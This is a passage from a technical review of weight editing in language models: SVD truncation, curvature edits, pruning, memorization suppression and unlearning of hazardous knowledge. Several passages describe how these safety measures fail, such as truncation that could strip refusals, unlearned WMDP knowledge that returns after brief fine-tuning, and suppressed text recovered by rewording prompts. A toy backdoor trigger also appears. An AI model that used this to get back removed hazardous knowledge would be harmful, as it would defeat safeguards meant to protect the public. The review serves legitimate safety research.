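Pythia-1B behaves similarly. Given "Madrid is located in", the full model assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After LASER, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", LASER raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 in a checkpoint from partway through pretraining.

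But the full model's continuation was "the north of Spain", so it already contained the fact. Chen and colleagues point out that the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" produces "Spain" without any edit. CounterFact scores GPT-J on a single token, so an answer that begins with "the" is marked wrong even if the rest would have been correct. Some of the rise from 13.3% to 24.1% may therefore come from the edited model starting fewer answers with words like "the", rather than from recovering hidden facts.

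### How much depends on the search

LASER has no rule for choosing its settings in advance. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best settings on 20% of each dataset and reported accuracy on the other 80%. The table lists the settings they selected for GPT-J, with layers numbered from 0 to 27. They selected the MLP input matrix every time, but the layer and the rank varied.

| Task | Layer | Rank kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
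|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 27 | 1% | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 27 | 1% | 51.8% | 65.9% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 27 | 10% | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Epistemic Reasoning (who knows what) | 26 | 1% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 24 | 1% | 50.2% | 56.2% |
| Bios Profession (job from a biography) | 18 | 1% | 75.6% | 82.1% |
| Bios Gender (gender from a biography) | 14 | 1% | 70.9% | 97.5% |
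| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 7 | 80% | 54.9% | 55.6% |

Testing on held-out questions guards against settings that suit only the examples used in the search, but it doesn't show that the edit works more generally, because those questions come from the same task and use the same prompt format. In the most dramatic result, on Bios Gender, accuracy rose by almost 27 points, but the average loss on the correct word worsened from 3.86 to 4.20. The model ranked the right label above the wrong one more often while giving it less probability overall, so the edit probably corrected a bias toward one of the two labels rather than improving the model's knowledge.

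In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) looked for a search that takes less compute than LASER's. By their count, LASER tries 504 edits per task on GPT-J (28 layers, two matrices per layer and nine levels of truncation). They used the gradient of the loss to shortlist five matrices, and used only 100 examples to choose among edits. This often worked as well as the full search. They think this is because LASER adapts mainly to the style of the prompts, which 100 examples are enough to reveal.

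The results could still change sharply with the examples used to choose settings or with the shortlist. On Epistemic Reasoning, choosing settings with the first 20% of the data gave 38.3%, while using 100 random examples gave 62.6%. On FEVER, the smaller sample removed nearly all of the gain. Restricting the search to the shortlist cut the Bios Gender result from 97.5% to 81.0%. If an edit reflected a stable division between general and dispensable structure, its results should not depend this much on how the search was done.

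The newest models with a published LASER test seem to be Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Chen and colleagues tested LASER on both models using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one worked example in the prompt, LASER raised Phi-3's score from 56.0% to 66.1% and Llama's from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the usual eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's score slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%. Eight examples already show a model what form the answer should take, so one would expect this pattern if LASER mostly helps with format.

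The effect of deleting singular values may also depend on whether it happens before or after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the directions with small singular values. This would explain why Sharma and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning, could improve performance by deleting them.

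The comparison isn't quite even, because fine-tuning can repair the damage when truncation comes first. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) also provides contrary evidence. It uses truncation to pick which weights of LLaMA-2-7B to fine-tune on mathematics, and this worked best when the truncation kept the largest singular values. The warning that Staats and colleagues draw from their result still matters for safety. Because refusals usually come from fine-tuning, a truncation meant to remove hazardous knowledge could remove the refusals instead, and LASER's effect on rare facts suggests that some of the knowledge might become easier to reach. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

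### What compression removes first

Compression gives a broader view than LASER of which abilities are fragile, because it cuts nearly all of a model's matrices, rather than one, to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) set individual weights to zero in six models of up to 33 billion parameters, using a method that keeps each layer's output as close as possible to the original. Their results bear on the separation of facts from skills, but not directly on singular values, because the method does not use an SVD.

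The study compared questions that the model must answer from memory with tasks whose answer depends on the prompt. Allowing a 5% relative drop in accuracy, the models could lose 30% to 40% of their weights when answering from memory, 50% to 60% when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and 70% when the passage contradicted a well-known fact and the model had to follow the passage. The models could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt after losing 60% of their weights. Separately trained smaller models showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to one pruning method.

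Facts were lost before skills because they need more of the network's capacity, not because the researchers found where the facts were, so the result only resembles the hoped-for separation. The skills that remained, such as finding an answer in a passage or fitting a rule to a few examples, are also much simpler than a long chain of reasoning.

Later studies of harder tasks found the opposite order. *UniComp* (2026) reports that a pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept 83.66% of its original score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40.15% on reasoning. A version with whole layers removed kept 92.25% on knowledge and 46.96% on reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) finds that deleting a single layer can sharply reduce performance in mathematics and programming while summarization stays largely stable. The layers responsible differ between models and tasks.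 *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become unusable when half their weights are pruned.

Differences between the tests probably explain much of this disagreement. Multiple-choice questions require a model only to recognize the right fact, which is easier than producing it from memory, as Jin and colleagues required. Small errors also accumulate over long reasoning, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time. Compression can therefore make reasoning look fragile even if it weakens each step no more than it weakens recall. Whatever the cause, someone editing a model's weights can't assume that reasoning will survive after facts are lost.

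Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, come closer to an experiment on spectra. They decompose the activations entering each layer, not the weights, and keep the directions along which the activations vary most. Halving the rank of the open model Mistral-7B in this way had very different effects on different abilities:

| Ability tested | Original | Half rank, by variance | Half rank, by variance and gradient |
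|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 84.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Factual recall (LAMA) | 54.1% | 42.8% | 50.4% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 62.3% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Multi-step reasoning (BBH) | 49.8% | 41.2% | 45.5% |

Ordinary truncation left grammar almost intact. Among facts, scores for dates of birth and death fell most, by 18.2 points, followed by quantities such as populations, by 15.8. Scores for statements about what kind of thing something is fell by only 4.2 points. Reasoning lost about 17% of its original score and factual recall about 21%. Truncation therefore separated grammar from almost everything else Shihab and colleagues tested, although they describe it as a filter that keeps syntax and discards facts.

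### Strength and importance

The last column of that table shows the results of keeping the same number of directions but choosing them by how sensitive the loss is to them as well as by how much the activations vary along them. This recovers two thirds of the lost factual recall, so directions that looked weak by variance alone were carrying facts. Compression across layers gives similar evidence. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports that cutting Llama 3.1 70B to 80% of its parameters gave a perplexity of 7.94 when the same fraction was cut from every layer, and 4.53 when a separate rank was chosen for each layer.

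Another problem with weight matrices is that the strength of a direction depends partly on how scale is split between neighboring matrices, which is arbitrary. In Llama's MLPs, one matrix produces a number for each hidden unit, the network multiplies that number by a gate, and a later matrix takes the result as input. If you multiply a unit's weights in the earlier matrix by 100 and divide its weights in the later one by 100, the network computes the same function.

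Suppose the earlier matrix has two hidden units whose weight vectors are perpendicular, with lengths 10 and 1. Its singular values are then 10 and 1, and truncation to rank one deletes the second unit. After the second unit's weights grow by a factor of 100, the singular values are 100 and 10, and the same truncation deletes the first unit, even though both networks gave identical answers before truncation. Weight decay discourages such uneven scaling, which may be why singular values are as informative as they are.

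Training usually puts much of what matters for average prediction into directions with large singular values. But the size of a singular value does not show how many inputs depend on the direction or what it contributes to the output. In LASER, the directions with small singular values held generic words and wrong answers. In BERT, they held something that fine-tuning needed, and in Mistral's activations, they held dates and populations. Someone who wanted to delete knowledge of virology would therefore have no reason to search one end of the spectrum before the other.

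## Removing low-curvature directions from pretrained language models

Curvature may be a better guide than singular value to what can be removed. Merullo and colleagues tested their curvature edit on OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public, so they could check what the model had memorized.

### Cutting recitation in OLMo-2

They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model to estimate its curvature with K-FAC, then edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. Each of OLMo's MLPs has gate and up projections, which take in the activation, and a down projection, which writes the result back. They edited only the gate and up projections, keeping the directions that hold 60% of the curvature mass. They searched thresholds from 60% to 90% and groups of up to three layers, so 60% was the most severe threshold they tried.

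To find memorized text, they sampled 112-token windows from training documents and kept those in which the model predicted all of the last 48 tokens correctly. They used half of the resulting 1,000 passages to choose settings and the other half for testing. A second test used 512 historical quotations, not used to choose settings, and required the model to supply only the last eight tokens of each.

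The table shows how much text each model recited exactly, and its perplexity on ordinary text.

| | 7B: training text | 7B: quotations | 7B: perplexity | 1B: training text | 1B: quotations | 1B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
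| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

The curvature edit removed most exact recitation, including of quotations that weren't used to tune it, but it also made general prediction substantially worse. The edited 7B model's perplexity was 22.84, close to the unedited 1B model's 23.19, so by this measure the edit removed nearly all of the 7B model's advantage over the 1B model.

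The scores for training text and quotations are not directly comparable, because getting 48 tokens in a row right is much harder than getting eight right. A model with a 94% chance of getting each token right would complete about 5% of the training passages and 61% of the quotations. Comparing methods on the same set of text is fairer.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) introduces Balanced Subnet, which learns a mask, or list of individual weights to switch off. The method gives every weight a score, and the scores determine which weights go into the mask. Training adjusts the scores so that switching off those weights raises the loss on a set of memorized passages. Because a weight is either on or off, the mask has no useful gradient, so the method updates the scores as if the on-off step were not there.

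A mask trained only to damage memorized text tends to include weights that also matter for other text. Balanced Subnet therefore adds a penalty for choosing weights that matter for unmemorized text. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the penalty on a small transformer trained to continue number sequences. They had planted a backdoor, a trigger that made the model repeat a fixed token. Without the penalty, the mask cut recitation of the backdoored sequences from 99.5% to 1.1%, but accuracy on ordinary sequences fell from 97.0% to 61.6%. With the penalty, recitation fell to zero and accuracy was 96.8%.

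On OLMo-2 7B, Balanced Subnet worked well on text like its training passages but left 60% of the quotations intact. Given the start of a memorized passage, the model masked by Balanced Subnet often repeated the word "measure", whereas the curvature-edited model usually produced a coherent alternative. On ordinary text, however, Balanced Subnet changed the ranking of the most likely next tokens less than the curvature edit did.

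The strongest competing method was plain SVD truncation, which Merullo and colleagues applied only to layer 21. On the 7B model, SVD and the curvature edit differed by about two training passages and seven quotations, and SVD had the lower perplexity. The curvature edit did clearly better only on the 1B model's quotations.

SVD's success is less surprising given where Merullo and colleagues applied it. In OLMo, singular directions separated memorized from ordinary text in the gate projections around layer 20, though they generally did not elsewhere. They suggest that strong singular directions may line up with the main directions of the incoming activations, which would make SVD a rough, data-free substitute for curvature, but they did not test this directly. The 7B results show that removing directions from late MLP layers can suppress recitation, but they are weak evidence that curvature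 is needed to choose those directions.

### From recitation to reasoning

The edit affected some abilities much more than others. Merullo and colleagues report that scores on logical reasoning tasks were 95% to 106% of their original values. The range was 93% to 99% for open-book questions, which come with a text containing the answer, and 74% to 86% for closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory. It was 66% to 74% for mathematics and only 3% to 16% for recitation. The table gives some of the individual results.

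| Task | Ability | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| TriviaQA with an article | Open-book questions | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| TriviaQA | Closed-book questions | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| PopQA | Closed-book questions | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

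This is the closest any experiment on a pretrained language model has come to separating general capability from removable knowledge. The two versions of TriviaQA are especially informative because the score fell 13 points when the model had to remember the answer but only 4 when it could read it.

These ranges cover only selected tasks, though, and the full results are less consistent. Multistep arithmetic fell well below the range for mathematics. On puzzles about deducing the order of several objects, the model's score was 108% of the original with three objects but 93% with seven. The improvement on Boolean expressions is 12 more correct answers out of 250.

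Merullo and colleagues also found signs of this range in the model's activations. In the edited layers, they compared how strongly different tasks activated the top tenth and the bottom half of the curvature directions. Simple arithmetic resembled memorized text, activating the bottom half relatively strongly. Open-book science questions resembled ordinary text, and memorized text activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as they did. This pattern roughly matches how badly the edit damaged each task, so differences in test difficulty alone don't explain the damage.

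The published results for these tasks cover only the curvature edit and Balanced Subnet, not SVD truncation. If SVD truncation produced the same range of effects, the cause would be what late MLP layers do rather than the curvature ordering. Balanced Subnet kept 98% of the TriviaQA score and 90% of the GSM8K score, so suppressing recitation does not have to reduce factual recall or arithmetic as much as the curvature edit did. But it lowered the word-sorting score from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left that score unchanged.

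Accuracy seems to have fallen most on the rarer kinds of facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as the largest city of a country. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers hardly changed. Their ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Rarity may not be the only cause. Companies change chief executives, so the training text probably contains conflicting answers, and a fact the model holds weakly may be easier to destroy.

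### Two explanations for the damage to arithmetic

The damage can be narrow, as one GSM8K problem shows. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many do they have together? The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly calculated that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

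A matching example of improved logic is less convincing. The problem was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "true" and the edited model answered "false", but the edited model made two errors in its working. It grouped the terms in the wrong order and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. Combining this with "and False" happened to give the right answer, so higher scores on true-or-false questions don't necessarily mean better reasoning.

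Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized many sums individually, so that removing memorized content removes them too. Goodfire compares this to people's reliance on multiplication tables. Alternatively, the model may calculate with a precise mechanism that it doesn't use for most text. Earlier research that they cite supports both possibilities. Some studies find that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules, and others find that they add numbers using a trigonometric method.

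We can't tell from curvature which of these explanations is right, because curvature doesn't distinguish stored facts from rarely used skills. If the second explanation is right, the edit destroys a skill as well as stored knowledge.

One could retrain the edited model on a few hundred sums and test it on others. If the edit had deleted individually stored sums, retraining should mainly restore the ones in the training set. If it had damaged a shared mechanism, performance should also recover on sums outside the training set. Goodfire suggests similar retraining as a way to restore useful abilities after the edit, but this might also bring back some of the memorized text.

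### Why LASER helped with rare facts

These results seem to contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, whose LASER edit improved recall most for rare facts. Both edits remove parts of the MLP input matrices in late layers.

But LASER ranks directions by singular value, while the curvature edit ranks them by curvature. They also act at different depths. LASER removed directions from GPT-J's last layer, and the curvature edit removed them from layers about three quarters of the way through OLMo-2. In OLMo-2's last layer, the strongest singular directions responded more to memorized text than to ordinary text. If GPT-J is similar, LASER kept the directions that held memorized facts and removed others that interfered with them.

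The models also differed in how much their accuracy could rise or fall. GPT-J answered only 13.3% of the CounterFact questions correctly before editing, and truncation could uncover answers hidden behind the generic words that Chen and colleagues studied. OLMo-2 already scored about 75% on the factual relations, so it probably had fewer hidden answers.

Finally, the two groups chose their settings for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues searched for the cut that most improved accuracy on the questions, while Merullo and colleagues searched for one that suppressed recitation without too much general damage. The second cut was harsher, raising perplexity by 20%, compared with about 4% for LASER on the input matrices, although the models and test texts differ.

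These differences between the experiments are well documented, but the idea that they explain the opposite results is conjecture. Researchers could test it by applying each edit separately to the same layers of one model and asking the same questions, but nobody seems to have done this.

The two groups also use "reasoning" differently. Chen and colleagues count factual recall as reasoning, because the model has to combine the subject and the relation in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues place factual recall closer to memorization, because the answer has to come from the weights. So when one group reports that truncation helps reasoning and the other reports that its edit hurts recall, they may be reporting results on the same kind of question.

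### What the edit leaves behind

A model can retain a passage that it no longer recites exactly. Given the opening words of the first *Harry Potter* book, the edited 7B model added "London" to the Dursleys' address and then continued with the original sentence, which would fail an exact test. The model also still recited the preamble to the US Constitution. That fits the averaging argument's prediction that widely repeated text is harder to remove, but the model lost the equally famous witches' chant from *Macbeth*.

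In a more systematic stress test, Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts, and the average length of exact recitation roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Balanced Subnet and SVD truncation showed similar increases. Two older unlearning methods did worse on the same kind of test in earlier work, where recitation rose from 19 to 35 tokens for one and from 23 to 36 for the other. The newer edits are therefore more robust, but different prompts can still recover some of what they appear to remove.

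Merullo and colleagues do not claim to remove memories completely. They expect that memorized text would tend to resurface after further training, but they did not report a relearning test. They also acknowledge that they needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. Goodfire hopes to automate that choice and describes the method as "not yet mature".

Independent support is limited, and no one seems to have completed a replication on a pretrained language model. Bernstein and colleagues reproduced the basic effect with exact Fisher matrices, but only in small networks trained for their experiments. A public project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, aims to repeat the OLMo-2 1B experiment. It provides code and a plan, but the results on its page are expected values taken from the original work. It also proposes ranking directions by the predicted damage from removing them,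 instead of by curvature alone. Comparing the two rankings could show whether the original edit works by finding rarely used directions or simply by making a large cut that still leaves the model working.

### Rare knowledge and hazardous knowledge

The curvature edit tends to remove knowledge that matters for few inputs, whatever its subject. Much hazardous knowledge is not especially rare. The biology needed to grow a virus overlaps with what appears in textbooks, medical advice and news reports, so it matters for many inputs. A company executive's name is harmless but matters for very little text.

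The benchmark results also support this. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7B model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its biology score fell only from 47.8% to 45.3%, and its computer science score barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%. Chemistry fell further, from 16.3% to 12.0%, but mathematics and physics also fell, so part of that loss may come from calculation errors. None of these subjects directly tests hazardous knowledge, but applying this edit for biosecurity would preserve about 95% of the model's biology score while removing most of its ability to name chief executives.

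The edit might still remove a laboratory protocol that appears in only a few documents. But the model would keep most of its ability to answer questions about text in the prompt, so a user who found the protocol elsewhere could still get help with it.

Nobody appears to have tested this edit on WMDP or any other benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The nearest test comes from McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. Their method, K-FADE, also uses K-FAC, but a forget set determines what it removes. Each step changes the weights in proportion to

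G⁻¹g,

where g is the direction that most quickly suppresses the hazardous text, and G is the curvature measured on the retain set. Multiplying by G⁻¹ shrinks the change in directions that the retain set depends on.

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1 on the retain set, and moving along either suppresses the hazardous text equally well. An ordinary gradient step of size 1 in both directions produces 2 units of suppression and a predicted increase in retain-set loss of ½(100 + 1), or 50.5. K-FADE divides each part of the step by its curvature, giving steps of 0.01 and 1. Roughly doubling both steps produces the same 2 units of suppression, with a predicted loss increase of only about 2.

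McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to the MLPs in layers 3 to 6 of Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.7% to 27.7%. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU, the activation-scrambling method, produced similar scores, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions a little over half as much as RMU did.

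This shows that curvature can help limit the side effects of an edit when a forget set specifies what to remove. The targeting was still imprecise. The edited model produced gibberish on some prompts about viruses or hacking, and its answers changed most in cell biology, virology and genetics. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents, the model also recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy on the biology questions.

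### Writing new facts into flat directions

If flat directions hold facts that few inputs use, they should also be a good place to add facts without disturbing other abilities. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) added facts to Llama 3 8B this way in *CrispEdit*. They estimated curvature on samples from Wikipedia, then fine-tuned the model on the new facts. At each step, they removed the part of the gradient in high-curvature directions, so training changed the weights only in the flatter ones.

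The table shows the results of adding 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| | New facts correct | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 69.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 67.9% |

Restricting training to flat directions preserved the model's skill at mathematics and instruction-following, and the model also learned more of the new facts. Ikram and colleagues suggest that keeping the model fluent helps it state what it has learned. The model answered 69.0% of reworded questions correctly, so it had learned more than fixed strings. Its recall still depended on the form of the prompt, and accuracy fell to 57.4% without the question-and-answer format. Estimating the curvature from as few as 100 samples was enough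 to preserve general abilities.

These results support the idea that a model can store facts in flat directions with little effect on widely used abilities. They need not contradict the OLMo-2 experiment, in which deleting flat directions lowered the model's GSM8K score by a third. CrispEdit makes limited additions to what those directions already hold, whereas the curvature edit sets their contents to zero. A low-curvature direction can tolerate small changes and still hold something the model needs. The two experiments also changed different matrices, with CrispEdit editing the down projections.

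CrispEdit could also have overwritten older facts without anyone noticing, because general benchmarks contain few questions about facts like the names of small companies' executives. The OLMo-2 results suggest that this kind of knowledge is most at risk. To stop new facts from overwriting one another, Ikram and colleagues add the curvature from each batch of edits to a running average, which steers later edits away from directions that earlier ones used. In their tests, the model kept most of the earlier edits. The same approach might protect chosen older facts during a removal, but the editor would have to list those facts in advance. Ikram and colleagues mention removing harmful content only as a possible future use.

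## Tests of whether stored text and facts can be located in particular weights

Cutting weights removes knowledge cleanly only if the knowledge sits in weights, or directions in the weights, that other abilities don't need, and if the editing method finds them. Most of the evidence so far comes from what models answer after an edit. Those answers can't show whether either condition holds, because a change elsewhere in the network can stop a model from giving an answer while leaving the stored knowledge in place.

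Researchers have tested more directly whether particular weights store a given text or fact, either by searching a trained network for the parts that store it or by inserting it into weights they chose.

### Memorized labels and passages

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for where image classifiers store memorized wrong labels. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% of the labels wrong, reset one layer to its random starting weights, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labeled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels, so the other layers already held enough information to reproduce them. This counts against Stephenson and colleagues' finding that memorization happens mostly in later layers.

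Maini and colleagues then switched off neurons one at a time, choosing at each step the one that mattered most for a single image and least for the others. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel as one neuron. Changing a memorized label took 5.1 neurons on average, and changing a correct one took 15.7. The neurons were scattered over several layers, in a similar pattern for both kinds of label. The small number shows that memorized labels are fragile, but these few neurons don't necessarily store them, because recall may take several steps through the network, and breaking any one step would change the answer.

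In one experiment, researchers also chose in advance where memorization would go, by training a network with some neurons active for every image and others active only for particular images. Switching off the image-specific neurons cut recall of the wrong labels added to the training data from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset. The unusual ones are the kind of example that, according to Feldman's theory, a learner has to memorize.

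Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) compared five methods for finding the MLP neurons behind a memorized passage in a language model, in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* In one test, they trained a small random set of MLP weights to memorize a sentence the model had never seen, then checked whether each method could pick out those weights. In the other, they took passages memorized in pretraining and switched off the neurons that each method identified. Both tests ranked the methods in the same order, which suggests that the methods do find neurons involved in memorization. With the best method, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the target passage's tokens. But with every method, it was hard to erase one passage without damaging others, because memorized passages share many of these neurons.

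*Guess or Recall?* (2025) offers a reason for this, based on earlier research. A memorized paragraph is not stored in one place. Many phrases in the text trigger what follows, and the model fills in the gaps with its general language ability. Studies also disagree about which layers are involved. Some trace memorization to lower layers, while another reduced it by switching off attention in the highest ones.

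Finding when a model recalls memorized text is easier than finding which weights store it. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared each token's probability under a model with its probability under a reference model that had seen less of the text. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of positions where the model's probability most exceeded the reference model's accounted for 30% to 89% of the total excess. Their method corrects the model's activations at such positions but does not change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction.

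### Finding a fact and changing it

Single facts looked easier to locate than passages. The best-known method is causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then copy activations from the run without noise into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measure how far the probability recovers. They take the layers that restore the answer to be where the model retrieves the fact.

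Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether these are also the best layers to edit. They used ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew with a false one at various layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between edit success and how strongly tracing located the fact there was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

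Causal tracing follows information through the activations, which may not show where to change the weights. Hase and colleagues also suggest that many layers can store a given fact and that some happen to do so. If so, an edit at one layer could override what another contributes.

An edit can override a fact without removing it from the weights. An MLP's output is a sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ is how strongly hidden unit i responds to the input and vᵢ is the vector it writes. Suppose two units respond to a question with strength 1, and training has made unit 1 add 3 to the correct answer's score while unit 2 adds nothing. An editor can change v₁ so that it adds nothing, or leave v₁ alone and change v₂ so that it subtracts 3. Both edits lower the answer's score by 3. But if only v₂ is changed, unit 1 still holds the answer, and any further training that weakens unit 2's new effect will bring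 it back. Testing the model's answers to that question can't distinguish the two edits, though a relearning test might.

### Random regions and lookup layers

Two controlled studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether knowing where facts are stored helps with unlearning them. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made sure they knew where the facts to be forgotten were stored. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, a tenth of them to be forgotten. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B on the other nine tenths, then trained each model on the remaining tenth while changing only a random 10% of its value vectors, the vectors vᵢ that the MLP units write.

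Lee and colleagues next ran four unlearning methods, including RMU, letting each change only the vectors that had learned the facts or only a different random 10%. Knowing the location made no clear difference, and none of the 16 comparisons came close to statistical significance. With one method on Llama, for example, the score for balancing forgetting and retention was 0.619 in the correct region and 0.625 in the wrong one. The researchers also trained each region directly to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never learned the facts, and the wrong region did about as well as the correct one.

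In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that location can matter a great deal. They studied how Gemma and Llama models recall which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided this recall into two stages. MLP layers fairly early in the network look up the athlete and add the sport to the activations, and later layers extract the sport and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations and noted where accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8. Causal tracing and a faster approximation of it, attribution patching, mostly selected later layers.

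They then made models unlearn the sport of every basketball player, changing only the selected parts. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport.

| Parts changed | Original question | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
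| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Editing the weights selected by attribution patching removed the answer completely in the original format, but the model still gave it in over three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers worked in both formats. That fits the explanation that editing a late layer blocks one route to the answer while the model still looks it up.

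The multiple-choice result does not prove that the knowledge was removed. The model scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it was avoiding the answer "basketball". It could do this for everyone because the forget set contained every basketball player.

In a harder test, Guo and colleagues changed the sports that models associated with 16 or 64 individual athletes. They then applied Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining on half of these athletes and testing on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Editing the lookup layers was therefore clearly better than following causal tracing, but editing the whole model, all the MLPs or randomly chosen parts was competitive with it.

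The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different parts of the network and used different tests. Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of vectors spread throughout the network, so both sets probably included parts of the lookup stage. Guo and colleagues compared different stages of recall. Lee and colleagues measured what the model could still answer, including how much of an answer it had to be given before it completed the rest, but did not retrain it. Guo and colleagues also found that most choices of location did about equally well on the questions used for editing. Differences appeared only when they changed the question format, retrained the model or examined its activations.

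The two studies also used different data. Guo and colleagues worked with facts from ordinary pretraining and trained on facts to keep as well as facts to forget. Lee and colleagues planted facts by fine-tuning and excluded unlearning methods that need retained data. Neither study compared the true location with a wrong one and then tried to recover the knowledge.

### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

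Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, came closer to that experiment. They built two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and knew which weights in each had learned certain personal data. The data included email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers for invented people.

They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and gave each group its own non-overlapping mask, a random 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings, normalization layers and last two transformer blocks. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models on a mixture of ordinary text, documents about the synthetic people, and questions and answers about them. Training on ordinary text could change every weight. When a document concerned someone in a particular group, the training code set the gradient to zero outside that group's mask. Other researchers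 use forms of this technique, called gradient masking, as a training method in its own right.

Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorize a useful amount, so 5% was close to the minimum. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. The researchers kept only people whose data the models could recite, and assigned three groups to the forget set and three to the retain set. Completely separate weights had therefore learned the two sets.

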